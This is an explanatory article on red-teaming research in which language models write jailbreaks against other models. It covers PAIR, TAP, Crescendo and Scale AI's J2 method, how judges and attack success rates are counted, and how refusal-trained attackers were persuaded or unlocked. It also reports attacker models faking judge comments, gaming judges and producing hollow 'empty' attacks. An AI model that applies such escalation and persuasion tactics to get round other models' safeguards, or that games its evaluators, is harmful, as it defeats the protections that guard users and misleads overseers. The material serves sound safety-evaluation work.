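# Frontier and reasoning models used to jailbreak other language models

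## How one language model attacks another, and how success is counted

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, malware or fraud. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Researchers then began using other language models to write them, because human testers are slow and expensive and because developers want to find a model's weaknesses before releasing it.

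The first attackers were mostly small models with little safety training. In 2025, several groups tried much stronger attackers, namely frontier models (the most capable at the time) and reasoning models (which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering). Such models usually refuse to help jailbreak another model, so the researchers had to get past these refusals before they could measure how well the models attacked. Their experiments bear on whether attackers are improving faster than developers are hardening the targets, and on how much refusals distorted earlier work, in which researchers chose attackers for willingness rather than skill.

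### What refusal training does

Refusal training comes late in a model's development. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often using human or machine ratings of its answers as the signal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many developers also add separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, so a jailbreak that works on the bare model may still fail against the finished product.

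Classic refusal training teaches a model to make a yes-or-no decision about the request, and attackers exploit this. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's reasoning model o3 for the same technical information in two wordings. The model answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused when it sounded a little more suspect. Much of what an attacker model does is search for the neutral-sounding wording.

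For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to r = h · s, where h measures how helpful the answer is and s measures how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a partial, high-level answer can get a fairly high reward. This makes jailbreaks harder to count, because a target trained this way can give an answer that is neither a refusal nor the forbidden content, and somebody has to decide whether that answer counts as a successful jailbreak.

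### The attacker, the target and the judge

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the task down as a search problem: given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. LLM(P) is the target's answer to the prompt, and JUDGE is whatever decides that the answer fulfils the goal. When a language model does the searching, the procedure usually runs like this:

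1. The researchers give the attacker model standing instructions that describe the task, together with one harmful request from a test set.
2. The attacker writes a message, and a script passes it to the target model.
3. The target answers.
4. The judge, usually a third model, scores the answer.
5. If the answer counts as a jailbreak, the run stops. If not, the message, the answer and the score go back to the attacker, which writes a revised message.

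*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called PAIR, which uses this loop. PAIR only needs to send messages to the target and read its replies, so it also works on commercial models. The main alternative at the time used the target's internal calculations to optimise strings of near-gibberish, and took about 256,000 queries per request.

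PAIR is a single-turn attack. The attacker keeps a full record of its attempts, but the target sees only the latest prompt, so it cannot detect the repeated probing. In a multi-turn attack, the target sees the conversation so far. The attacker can then start with something harmless and move in small steps, each building on what the target has already said. The drawback is that earlier refusals and suspicious questions also stay in view.

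Many set-ups use two judges. One gives the attacker feedback during the attack, and the other reads the transcripts afterwards and produces the published number. They are kept separate because an attacker that sees a judge's scores can learn to satisfy that judge without jailbreaking the target. For this reason, Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) hid the final judge's instructions and verdicts from the attacker.

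### Where a willing attacker comes from

When an attacker model refuses to take part, the measurement of its ability is biased. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a strong model would break 80% of requests if it always took part, but it declines half of them. It scores 40%, so a weaker model that never declines and breaks 50% looks like the better attacker. Models can also refuse to serve as judges. *JailbreakBench* reports that Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, often refused when tried in that role.

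Researchers have found four ways to get an attacker model that won't refuse the task. The oldest is to choose an uncensored model or one with little refusal training. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) names the open models Vicuna-13b and Mixtral-8x7b as the usual choices. The models of that period that would do the task were not the capable ones, so a low success rate might reflect a strong target or a mediocre attacker.

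Another way is to train a capable model further to remove its refusals. Panfilov and colleagues call this unlocking, and they did it to 22 models so that refusals would not confound their comparison. Unlocking requires access to the model's weights (its numerical parameters), so only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could unlock their own closed models for use as attackers. Retraining could also damage a model's general abilities, so the group used the unlocked attackers' benchmark scores rather than the originals'.

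When a model's weights are closed, researchers can try to persuade it to attack other models. Scale AI's J2 attackers are refusal-trained models that were first jailbroken in conversation so that they would jailbreak others. Their refusal training remains in place, and they sometimes start refusing again partway through an attack.

Researchers can also simply instruct a model to attack another, and some models comply. Chao, Robey and colleagues directed their attackers with written instructions alone, and researchers in Stuttgart and Alicante later did the same with reasoning models. This approach takes the least effort and avoids doubt about whether some special treatment changed the attacker. But it selects for models that happen to comply, and a model may comply with some requests and refuse others.

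### What an attack success rate measures

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because papers mostly report the fraction of goals achieved, not the fraction of attacks that worked. If forty messages fail and the next one succeeds, the ASR counts one successful request and leaves out the forty failures.

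The requests most often come from HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built because earlier papers each used their own test and nobody could compare the results. Of its 510 harmful requests, 400 are text only, and 200 of those form the "standard" set of short, self-contained requests. A language model that the team trained as a classifier counts an answer as a success if the target did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so malware that would not run still counts. This rule is sensible for testing whether refusals hold, because it keeps the target's competence out of the score, but an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% does not measure how much of the output could be used to cause harm.

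The number of requests in a study limits how small a difference between attackers it can detect. Kritz and colleagues used the 200 standard requests; Panfilov and colleagues used the first 50. If one treats the requests as a random sample, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way with 50 requests, and 7 with 200. A ten-point gap between two attackers on 50 requests may therefore be due to chance.

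The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than all of this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one attack, which translates requests into less common languages, at 96.0% with a judge that only looks for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a language model following a detailed grading scheme. Of the 50 selected answers they read from one target, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Better judges also make mistakes. *JailbreakBench* tested judges on 300 examples labelled by three experts. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the experts 78.3% of the time and wrongly reported a jailbreak in 26.8% of the negative cases, while GPT-4 agreed with them 90.3% of the time. Some of the examples were harmless ones chosen because they resembled harmful ones, so the error rate on a run of flat refusals should be much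 lower. Still, on this evidence, Panfilov and colleagues are a bit generous in describing the HarmBench classifier as known for high agreement with humans.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 25, this comes to about 72%. The attack is no more likely to work on the twenty-fifth try than on the first, but a paper that allows 25 tries will report a success rate of 72% instead of the 5% it would report with one try. A 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries and to 98% over 392.

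The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues found. One method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. They also sent a set of unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had reached 88% on that model, with a different judge. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of an attacker's skill unless it exceeds the rate achieved by repeating the unaltered request.

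The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a target model never complies but the judge wrongly reports a jailbreak in 2% of its answers, 25 attempts per request will produce a false "success" on about 40% of requests, assuming the errors are independent.

The formula is only a baseline, because real requests differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but the ASR after 25 attempts is about 46%, not 72%, and can never pass 50%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. They derive that for large N, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly like N^(−α), where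 a small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower ASR than another after a single attempt but a higher ASR by 15 attempts.

The independence assumption also fails. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run in which a hundred attempts sent the same prompt to a target with its randomness switched off. They differed only through small irregularities in how the server processed them, so the run was closer to one attempt than to a hundred. Attempts are not independent either when an attacker reads its failures and revises, since its later attempts should be better than its earlier ones. If its success climbs faster than the formula predicts from the first attempt, that is some evidence that it is learning rather than just trying again. Multi-turn attacks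 are harder to count, because a six-turn conversation can count as one attempt or six.

### Pooled success rates

Researchers pool results over attempts when they count a request as broken if any of 25 attempts succeeded. They can also pool over attackers, targets, or everything at once. In the invented example below, two attackers each try ten requests on two targets. Each cell lists the requests that one attacker broke on one target.

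| | Target X | Target Y | Either target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 1, 2, 3, 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) | 1, 2, 3, 4 (40%) |
| Attacker B | 3, 4, 5 (30%) | 5, 6 (20%) | 3, 4, 5, 6 (40%) |
| Either attacker | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (50%) | 1, 5, 6 (30%) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 (60%) |

No attacker succeeds on more than 40% of requests against any target, and the average over the four pairings is 25%. The rate pooled over both attackers and targets is 60%. Pooling over attackers makes sense for a developer who wants to know the worst case, since a malicious user needs only one attacker that works. Pooling over targets is harder to defend as a measure of safety, because 60% is not the rate for any single model that someone could use.

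Reporting the best single result raises the success rate less than pooling does. Panfilov and colleagues run four attack methods for each pair of models and keep the highest of the four rates. For target X in the table, keeping the best attacker gives 40%, whereas pooling gives 50%, because attacker B broke request 5 and attacker A did not. Adding attackers to a pool can never lower the pooled rate. A study that uses ten attackers will make a model look weaker than a study that uses two, even if the model has not changed. A rise in the pooled rate from one year's paper to the next is therefore poor evidence that attackers are gaining an advantage.

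## Earlier attacks and the choice of attackers that would not refuse

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published several attacks in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. Later studies reused the procedures from these attacks and often the attacker models too. PAIR set the pattern for both the procedures and the choice of attacker model.

### PAIR

PAIR runs the loop of attacker, target and judge many times in parallel. In the 2023 version, Chao and colleagues opened 20 conversations with the attacker for each harmful request and limited each to three rounds, so the target received at most 60 messages. Before each new message, the attacker wrote a short note on how to improve on the last one. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The search stopped at the first 10 or when the rounds ran out.

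The group tested PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection with many near-duplicates. PAIR got GPT-4 to comply with 62% of them and Google's PaLM-2 with 72%, but Llama-2 with only 10% and two early Claude models with 6% each.

The attacker behind these numbers was Vicuna-13B, a small open model fine-tuned from Llama-2. Chao and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing it, both practical rather than about its skill at jailbreaking. First, PAIR depends on detailed standing instructions, which the group could then set only on open models, in practice Llama-2 or Vicuna. Second, Llama-2 was so cautious that it often refused harmless prompts.

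The group also tried GPT-3.5 as the attacker against PaLM-2. It succeeded on 58% of the requests, compared with 72% for Vicuna, which was a surprise because GPT-3.5 does better on general benchmarks. They suggested that Vicuna had fewer safeguards and was more likely to use unethical approaches, that it followed the instructions more closely, and that they could control an open model's output format better. Only the first explanation is about refusal, and the experiment can't separate it from the other two. The gap is also only seven requests out of 50, which could be chance. But the 2024 revision of the paper, which made Mixtral-8x7B the default attacker, again reported a higher success rate for Vicuna (78%) than for GPT-3.5 (69%), with Mixtral at 88%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 experiments, was the judge and never the attacker.

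Vicuna may have learned little from its failures. Against GPT-3.5, a message was most likely to succeed in the first or second round of a conversation, and further rounds added less and less. Results got worse past 50 rounds, apparently because the attacker got stuck repeating itself, so the group ran many short conversations instead of a few long ones. Some of the decline would happen with any attacker, since the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones for later rounds. But a stronger attacker might have made much better use of the third round and beyond. Even a small model seemed to attack better when it first wrote notes on what had gone wrong, since success against PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56% when the group dropped these notes.

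### TAP, Crescendo and GOAT

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's separate conversations into a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that are no longer requests for the forbidden content, and the target answers the rest. The ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, and the search runs for up to ten rounds.

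TAP kept PAIR's defaults of Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, a sensible choice for comparing the two search methods. Success against GPT-4 rose from 60% with PAIR to 90% with TAP, and since the attacker was the same, the improvement came from the search method. Claude 3 Opus looked fairly robust to Vicuna under PAIR, which succeeded 24% of the time, but much less so under TAP, which succeeded 60% of the time, although TAP also sent about twice as many messages. Without branching, TAP's success against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the reduced attack was repeated 40 times per request and any success counted. TAP's results don't show how a better attacker would have done with either method.

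Mehrotra and colleagues also chose an uncensored model for its willingness to write harmful requests. It wrote variants of the original 50 for a second test set of 123.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, a multi-turn attack from Microsoft that used a much stronger attacker, GPT-4. The attack opens with a harmless question related to the forbidden request, and each later message builds on the target's previous answer. If the target refuses, the software deletes that exchange from the target's history and the attacker rephrases, up to ten times.

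The group measured the effect of the build-up on a mild case, getting Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The model's probability of complying with the final question was 99.9% after two lead-up questions and 17.3% when they skipped the first. It fell below 1% when the final question named the word by its usual euphemism instead of referring back to the conversation, so the attack depended mostly on what the target had already written.

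Russinovich and colleagues noted that Crescendo's performance depends on the attacker model's capabilities, and that safety training can make the model resist writing the attack. GPT-4 may have written it partly because most of the individual messages look harmless.

For a fair comparison, they also reran rival attacks with GPT-4 as the attacker, on the same 50 requests that Chao and colleagues had used. With GPT-4 as the target, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests in an average run and Crescendo on 56%. PAIR therefore did worse in a single run with GPT-4 as its attacker than with Vicuna in the original test, where it succeeded on 62%. Refusals by GPT-4 would explain this, but so might differences in the judge's instructions, in the version of GPT-4, or in how the group picked a winning prompt from each run. The result is therefore only weak evidence that refusals were the cause.

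Refusals also affected the judging. GPT-4, which served as Crescendo's judge as well, sometimes recognised that an answer fulfilled the harmful task but refused to mark it as a success, citing its safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added a second judge to catch such cases. A refusal-trained model can thus lower the measured success rate by refusing to attack or by refusing to score a successful attack as a success.

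Crescendo is still in use. *PsychoPass* (2026) runs it through PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for this kind of testing, with a limit of eight turns and two deletions, where the original allowed ten of each. Crescendo is a procedure that can be run with different attackers and budgets, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

GOAT, a multi-turn attack that Pavlova and colleagues published in 2024, used a private model as its attacker. Other researchers could follow the procedure but could not rerun it with the same attacker. Any later comparison had to quote GOAT's published figures or substitute another model, which might be weaker, stronger or more prone to refuse.

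### What a low score can hide

In these attacks, the attacker reads the harmful request in plain words because it has to know what to aim for, while the target usually sees only a disguised version. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might therefore refuse to write the attack, yet answer the disguised request when it is the target.

When a run ends without a jailbreak, the attacker may have refused openly. It may instead have returned a message in the right format with no real attack in it. Or it may have made a genuine attempt that the target resisted, and only in that case does the failure say anything about the target. Let r be the share of requests that the attacker openly refuses, e the share for which it produces an empty attack, and s its success rate on the rest. Then

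ASR = (1 − r − e) · s

An ASR of 15% could come from an attacker that tried on every request and succeeded on 15% of them, or from one that made a genuine attempt on only a fifth of the requests and succeeded on three quarters of those.

More recently, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), from George Mason University and Amazon, reported in *ATTCK-R* that attacker refusal was still a problem. They built a multi-turn attack in which the attacker plans several turns ahead, records what has worked, and can return to an earlier point when a conversation goes wrong. Most of the instruction-tuned models they tried would not act as the attacker, even when the instructions described the task as safety testing. Only the Qwen-3 family, open models from Alibaba, complied consistently across the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

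For comparison, the group tried Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than any of their three Qwen-3 attackers. The table shows the share of requests on which Llama produced a usable attack, alongside the Qwen-3 attackers' success rate on the same targets.

| Target | Qwen-3 attackers, ASR | Llama-3.3-70B, usable attack produced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 17% |

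Llama-3.3-70B could not have succeeded on more than 21% of requests against any of these targets, because it wrote no usable attack for the rest. The smallest Qwen-3 attacker has less than a hundredth as many parameters (0.6 billion) but averaged a 65% success rate across the targets. The Llama results alone would have made three rather fragile models look robust.

An appendix to the paper describes how Llama-3.3-70B's refusals made it fail as an attacker. The attack software requires a reply with fixed fields for the tactics, the plan, the reasoning and the next message. When the model refused openly, it usually ignored this format, so the software could not read the reply and the run ended, sometimes at the first turn. In other runs the model filled in every field but wrote nothing adversarial, and it and the target talked at length without any real jailbreak attempt.

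Empty attacks distort the measurement more than open refusals do. An open refusal crashes the run, so researchers notice it. An empty attack leaves a complete transcript in which the target never says anything harmful, and a judge that reads only the target's answers will record a successful defence. Rahman and colleagues say that enforcing the output format can reduce open refusals. But a model that would otherwise refuse may fill the required fields with something harmless, and researchers could then miss the failure. Extensively rewriting the instructions made empty attacks less common, but they were still too common for these models to be useful.

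How far this generalises is uncertain because it depends on the instructions, and GPT-4 had written Crescendo attacks two years earlier. Rahman and colleagues consider the shortage of willing attackers the main limitation of their results, and they argue for restricted facilities where researchers could test with stronger attackers. Other groups had already worked around the shortage in 2025 by unlocking models or persuading them to attack.

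### Hard target or weak attacker?

Developers kept improving their models' refusals, while many researchers kept using familiar attackers. A hypothetical example shows how misleading this practice can be. A weak attacker never refuses, and a strong attacker, as released, refuses a random 80% of requests to attack. Each attacks an older and a newer target.

| | Older target | Newer target |
|---|---|---|
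| Weak attacker, never refuses | 60% | 15% |
| Strong attacker, refuses 80% of requests | 18% | 15% |
| Strong attacker, refusals removed | 90% | 75% |

The newer target is harder to break, since the attack success rate falls in every row, but the improvement is modest against a capable attacker. Once the strong attacker stops refusing, it still succeeds on three quarters of the requests. A group that kept the weak attacker would instead report that attack success had fallen by three quarters, and would probably credit the developers. A second group that tested the newer target with the strong attacker as released would also get 15%, and the two groups might take their agreement as confirmation that the newer target is robust.

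Dividing the 15% in the middle row by the fifth of requests that the attacker accepted gives the right answer, 75%, only because the refusals in the example are random. A real attacker probably refuses the most blatant requests most often, and the target may also be best defended against those. If so, the accepted requests would be easier than average, and the division would overstate the attacker's success on the full set.

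Something like the top row may have happened with Llama-2. PAIR jailbroke it on only 10% of the requests, which Chao and colleagues took as some support for its extensive safety training. But the older method that optimises near-gibberish strings succeeded on 54% of the same requests. That method needs access to the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a better-written prompt would have worked, but it does show that Llama-2 could produce much more forbidden content than Vicuna elicited with PAIR.

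### Are the old results lower bounds?

If the early attackers were weak, one might read every old success rate as a lower bound, because a better attacker would have done at least as well. This holds if the target's version, its protections and the number of attempts stay the same, and if the judge is right. TAP's gains over PAIR fit this reasoning well. A lower bound is most informative when it is high. With attackers of at most 32 billion parameters, Rahman and colleagues jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they had given an extra safety prompt, on 61% of the JailbreakBench requests. Strong attackers that don't refuse would presumably succeed more often.

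A judge's mistakes can spoil the bound, especially when the rate is low. PAIR's 6% on each Claude model is three requests out of 50, with up to 60 judged answers per request, so a few wrong verdicts could account for all of it. Rahman and colleagues checked their own judge against human labels on 279 conversations. It reported a violation in 15 of the 157 that had none, and missed 18 of the 122 that did. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, then

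measured ASR = (1 − β) · true ASR + α · (1 − true ASR)

With the group's slightly pessimistic values, α = 0.12 and β = 0.15, a target that never complied would score 12%, and one that always complied would score 85%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 44%. The measured rate is too low above that point and too high below it, so below it the measured rate isn't a lower bound.

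Rahman and colleagues put the true rate behind their 70.6% average at about 70%, but this looks like an arithmetic error, since (0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) is about 0.80. The 80% isn't reliable either, because the formula assumes one verdict per request, whereas their judge scores every turn and the attack can retry, so false alarms accumulate. As a result, the rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out is higher than the 44% the formula gives.

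An attack's success rate on a bare model is also not a lower bound for a product with added safeguards. Rahman and colleagues ran an earlier attack called GALA on the same models with and without the safety prompt, and its average success rate was 89.6% without the prompt and 60.8% with it. Nor is the rate a lower bound for later versions of a model, since Chao and colleagues noted in 2023 that updates to OpenAI's GPT models had reduced attack success.

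The number of attempts also matters. Crescendo succeeded on 98% of the requests to GPT-4 in at least one of ten runs, but on 56% in an average run. The 98% figure is a lower bound for someone willing to run the whole attack ten times, but it is far too high for a single run.

Researchers can't tell from lower bounds alone whether newer models are harder to break, even if the bounds are sound. Suppose they could break an old model on at least 60% of requests and its successor on at least 15%. The true rates against the best available attacker might be 95% and 15%, which would be great progress, or 60% and 95%, which would mean the successor is easier to break. To measure the trend, researchers need to run the same capable and willing attackers against both models, with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

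## Scale AI's experiment: persuading refusal-trained models to attack

Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and testing, looked for a way to use capable closed models as attackers. Kritz and colleagues found that one conversation written by a human tester made Claude 3.5 Sonnet willing to jailbreak other models, and that the same conversation worked unchanged on most of the other models they tried. They first published their paper in February 2025. In a revision later that year, they added newer attackers, several of them reasoning models, and claimed that models are quickly becoming more vulnerable to copies of themselves.

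Scale AI kept the conversation private to limit misuse, though it said any dedicated team could find something similar. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the experiment with exactly the same attackers. Scale AI likewise couldn't rerun GOAT, so it could only compare that attack with its own qualitatively.

### Planning, attack and debrief

An experienced tester gave the attacker models nine general strategies, some detailed and some leaving nearly everything to the model. For each harmful request, the attacker used one strategy at a time and worked in cycles of three stages.

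1. **Planning:** The attacker receives the request and the strategy and writes out how it will proceed. The target sees none of this.
2. **Attack:** The attacker holds a conversation with the target for a fixed number of turns.
3. **Debrief:** A judge model reports whether the attack worked and why. The attacker then reviews the conversation, scores itself out of five and states whether it could do better.

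After a failure, the next cycle uses the same strategy. The plan, the conversation and the debrief all stay in the attacker's context (the text it can read while writing), so by the tenth cycle it has nine failures to draw on. The target has no record of earlier conversations. If ten cycles fail, the software erases the attacker's record of them and moves on to the next strategy. The group also tried giving the attacker all nine strategies at once and letting it choose, but this gave worse results.

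Nine strategies with ten cycles each allow up to 90 conversations per request. At six turns per conversation, the target can receive up to 540 messages, compared with at most 60 under PAIR. A request counts as broken if any of the 90 conversations succeeds.

Most attackers needed at least six cycles per strategy to be useful, which Kritz and colleagues attribute to learning from past failures. But more cycles also mean more attempts, which would raise the success rate even without learning. Running the same number of cycles with the memory wiped after each would separate the two effects. Their finding that more strategies produced more jailbreaks has the same problem, since each added strategy brings up to ten more cycles.

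Longer conversations didn't always help. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with three turns and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with six. Beyond that, both drifted from the harmful request into irrelevant conversation. The group chose these settings on the first 50 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the target, then included the same 50 in the final test of 200, which probably slightly inflates the results against GPT-4o.

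### Attackers that overrated their own success

In early runs, the attacker judged its own attempts and counted too many as successes. Some of the answers it counted looked alarming but were harmless, such as instructions that made sense only within a fictional story. The group therefore used GPT-4o as the judge instead.

That fix created a new risk. The attacker sees GPT-4o's verdict and reasons in every debrief, so it could learn to pass GPT-4o's check without doing the task (a form of reward hacking). To guard against this, a request counts as broken only if GPT-4o accepts the conversation and the hidden final judge gives it the top score.

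The judges' instructions guard against several kinds of false success. GPT-4o must ignore harmful content that the attacker supplied and the target only repeated. The hidden judge must discount harms that depend on things that don't exist. It must also give a very low score to an attacker that fakes a comment from a judge, which, according to the instructions, may happen in rare cases.

The second, hidden judge also limits the false successes that build up over repeated attempts. If GPT-4o wrongly accepted 2% of conversations (an invented rate) and the target never complied, 90 conversations would produce a false success on about 84% of requests. If the hidden judge evaluates only the first conversation GPT-4o accepts, and wrongly confirms one in ten of those, that share falls to about 8%. The benefit shrinks if both judges make the same mistakes, which is likely when realistic fiction is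 hard to tell from usable instructions.

The judges weren't independent of the models under test either. GPT-4o judged attacks on GPT-4o, and may have been lenient about content it had just been persuaded to write. The revised version used OpenAI's o3 as the hidden judge because it had agreed with people better than GPT-4o had in the group's own checks. But o3 was also one of the attackers, so it judged conversations that another copy of itself had steered. It is unknown whether this raised o3's score, which a third model or human readers could have settled. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), almost every jailbreak paper depends on an automated judge, and researchers rarely test the judge itself.

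### Willing models and capable models

Kritz and colleagues first compared five attackers on the same 50 requests, all against GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October Sonnet got it to comply with almost all 50. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Sonnet's developer, never succeeded on more than 20%. The target, judges and procedure were also the same for all five, so the difference came from the attacker. This is much better evidence than any comparison between separate papers that weak attackers make targets look more robust than they are.

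The other two attackers also did badly, for different reasons. One of them, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept refusing. Even when it agreed to continue, it often went back to refusing a few turns later. The October version, released under the same name, was among the best attackers in the study. A group that tested only the June version would have recorded a very low attack success rate, which would have been almost no evidence of how well a Claude model could write jailbreaks.

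Of the usable attackers, the October Sonnet was the most likely to back out, usually while planning its first attack, although the software could get most of these runs going again. In one debrief, it also noted that it tended to retreat when a conversation was making progress. That could be poor tactics, or refusal training could have weakened the attack without causing an open refusal. If refusal training was the cause, Sonnet's scores still understate its ability.

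GPT-4o was willing to attack but wrote poor jailbreaks. Kritz and colleagues were surprised and suspected that their instructions didn't suit the model. That seems plausible, since its predecessor GPT-4 had written effective Crescendo attacks. GPT-4o might also have been producing empty attacks, in which case its poor results would be partly due to refusal.

In the revised version, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was unusable as an attacker because it misread its role in the exchange. It had attacked successfully under a simpler set-up in the Stuttgart and Alicante experiment, so a willing and capable model can also fail because it is poorly suited to the procedure.

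### The first results

For the main test, the group used the two best attackers on all 200 standard HarmBench requests. The table gives the attack success rates from the first version of the paper.

| Attacker | Gemini 1.5 Pro as target | GPT-4o as target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as target | Llama 3.1 405B as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 93.0% | 24.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 91.0% | 14.5% | 93.5% |
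| Either attacker | 96.5% | 98.5% | 29.5% | 100.0% |

The paper's abstract reverses the GPT-4o results, giving 93% for Sonnet and 91% for Gemini, and Kritz and colleagues repeated that order in their announcement. The results table and the introduction both list 93% for Gemini, so the abstract is probably wrong. The gap is only four requests out of 200, too small to rank the two attackers.

Three of the four targets had almost no defence against the attackers. Sonnet was the exception, and the group thought Anthropic's safety training might explain why. They also wrote that the two attackers together could jailbreak almost all requests on all targets, but this is clearly untrue of Sonnet, where the pooled success rate was 29.5%.

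Kritz and colleagues took the higher pooled rates as evidence that the two attackers have different abilities. But running Gemini twice would also raise the pooled rate, which weakens that evidence. Against Sonnet, the figures imply that both attackers succeeded on 18 of the same requests, whereas independent successes would overlap on only about seven, so the attackers were largely finding the same easy requests. To show that different abilities raised the rate, Gemini and Sonnet together would have to beat two separate runs of Gemini.

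The group also described what they called a new failure mode, in which someone who can't get a model to answer a harmful request directly may be able to persuade it to jailbreak another copy of itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke its own copy on 91% of requests. But persuading a model to attack doesn't necessarily give access to everything else it refuses. Sonnet was just as willing to attack and jailbroke GPT-4o on 91% of requests, but it succeeded on only 14.5% against its own copy.

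Kritz and colleagues worried about how hard the attackers pushed. In one debrief, Gemini wrote that the material it was seeking could have catastrophic consequences, and then that it needed to push further. The researchers thought it debatable whether this was misaligned behaviour, since the model was working on the correct premise that it was helping with a safety test. Their practical concern was that if a target had internet access or could run code, a successful attack might cause real harm during the test.

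### Reasoning models as attackers

The revised version added the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 and five models that can reason before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still one of the hardest targets, o3 had the highest success rate of any attacker, at 60.5%. o3 also had the highest rate against o4-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind.

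The result against Sonnet 3.5 is more informative than the higher one against GPT-4o. Attacks on GPT-4o already succeeded on 93% of requests, so a better attacker had little room to improve, and the increase to 97.5% is nine requests. Against Sonnet 3.5, the best single attacker went from 24% to 60.5%, or from 48 requests to 121. The change of hidden judge might explain some of this increase, but probably not all 73 requests.

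It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reasoning. The reasoning models were mostly newer than the first attackers and more capable in general. GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison for o3, because OpenAI released the two within days of each other. Of the two, o3 was more successful against Sonnet 3.5, but it was also stronger on many general benchmarks. The planning stage has every attacker think in writing before it starts, which gives the non-reasoning models some of the same advantage. A direct test would run one model with and without reasoning, which is possible with Sonnet 3.7.

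Kritz and colleagues ran attackers both with the human strategies and with only their own ideas. If a model attacks just as well without the strategies, the only human contribution is the conversation that persuaded it to attack. The strategies significantly helped Sonnet 3.7, one of the best attackers, against o4-mini, one of the newest targets. This surprised the researchers, which suggests that they expected a strong reasoning model to manage without human guidance. The size of the benefit is uncertain unless both conditions allow the same number of cycles, because otherwise an attacker with nine strategies gets many more attempts.

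The human and machine contributions are also not entirely separate, because a J2 attacker, used as an ordinary chatbot, helped write several of the human strategies and some of the software.

### People and other attacks as a baseline

For comparison, Scale AI had six of its own staff attack GPT-4o on the 200 requests. All six had experience testing at least two frontier models. Up to three of them worked on each request, one after another, for at most 30 minutes each. Other testers checked the successes, because Scale AI trusted its staff's judgment more than GPT-4o's. An answer counted only if it fulfilled all the main parts of the request.

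The human testers succeeded on 98% of the requests. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on 97.5%, one request fewer, and the revised paper describes it as matching expert human testers. That is fair for the totals, but the conditions differed. The testers had 90 minutes and their results were checked by people, while Sonnet had dozens of conversations and its results were checked by two language models. Because both succeeded almost every time, the comparison also can't show which is better, even if a person needed, for example, one conversation where the model needed forty.

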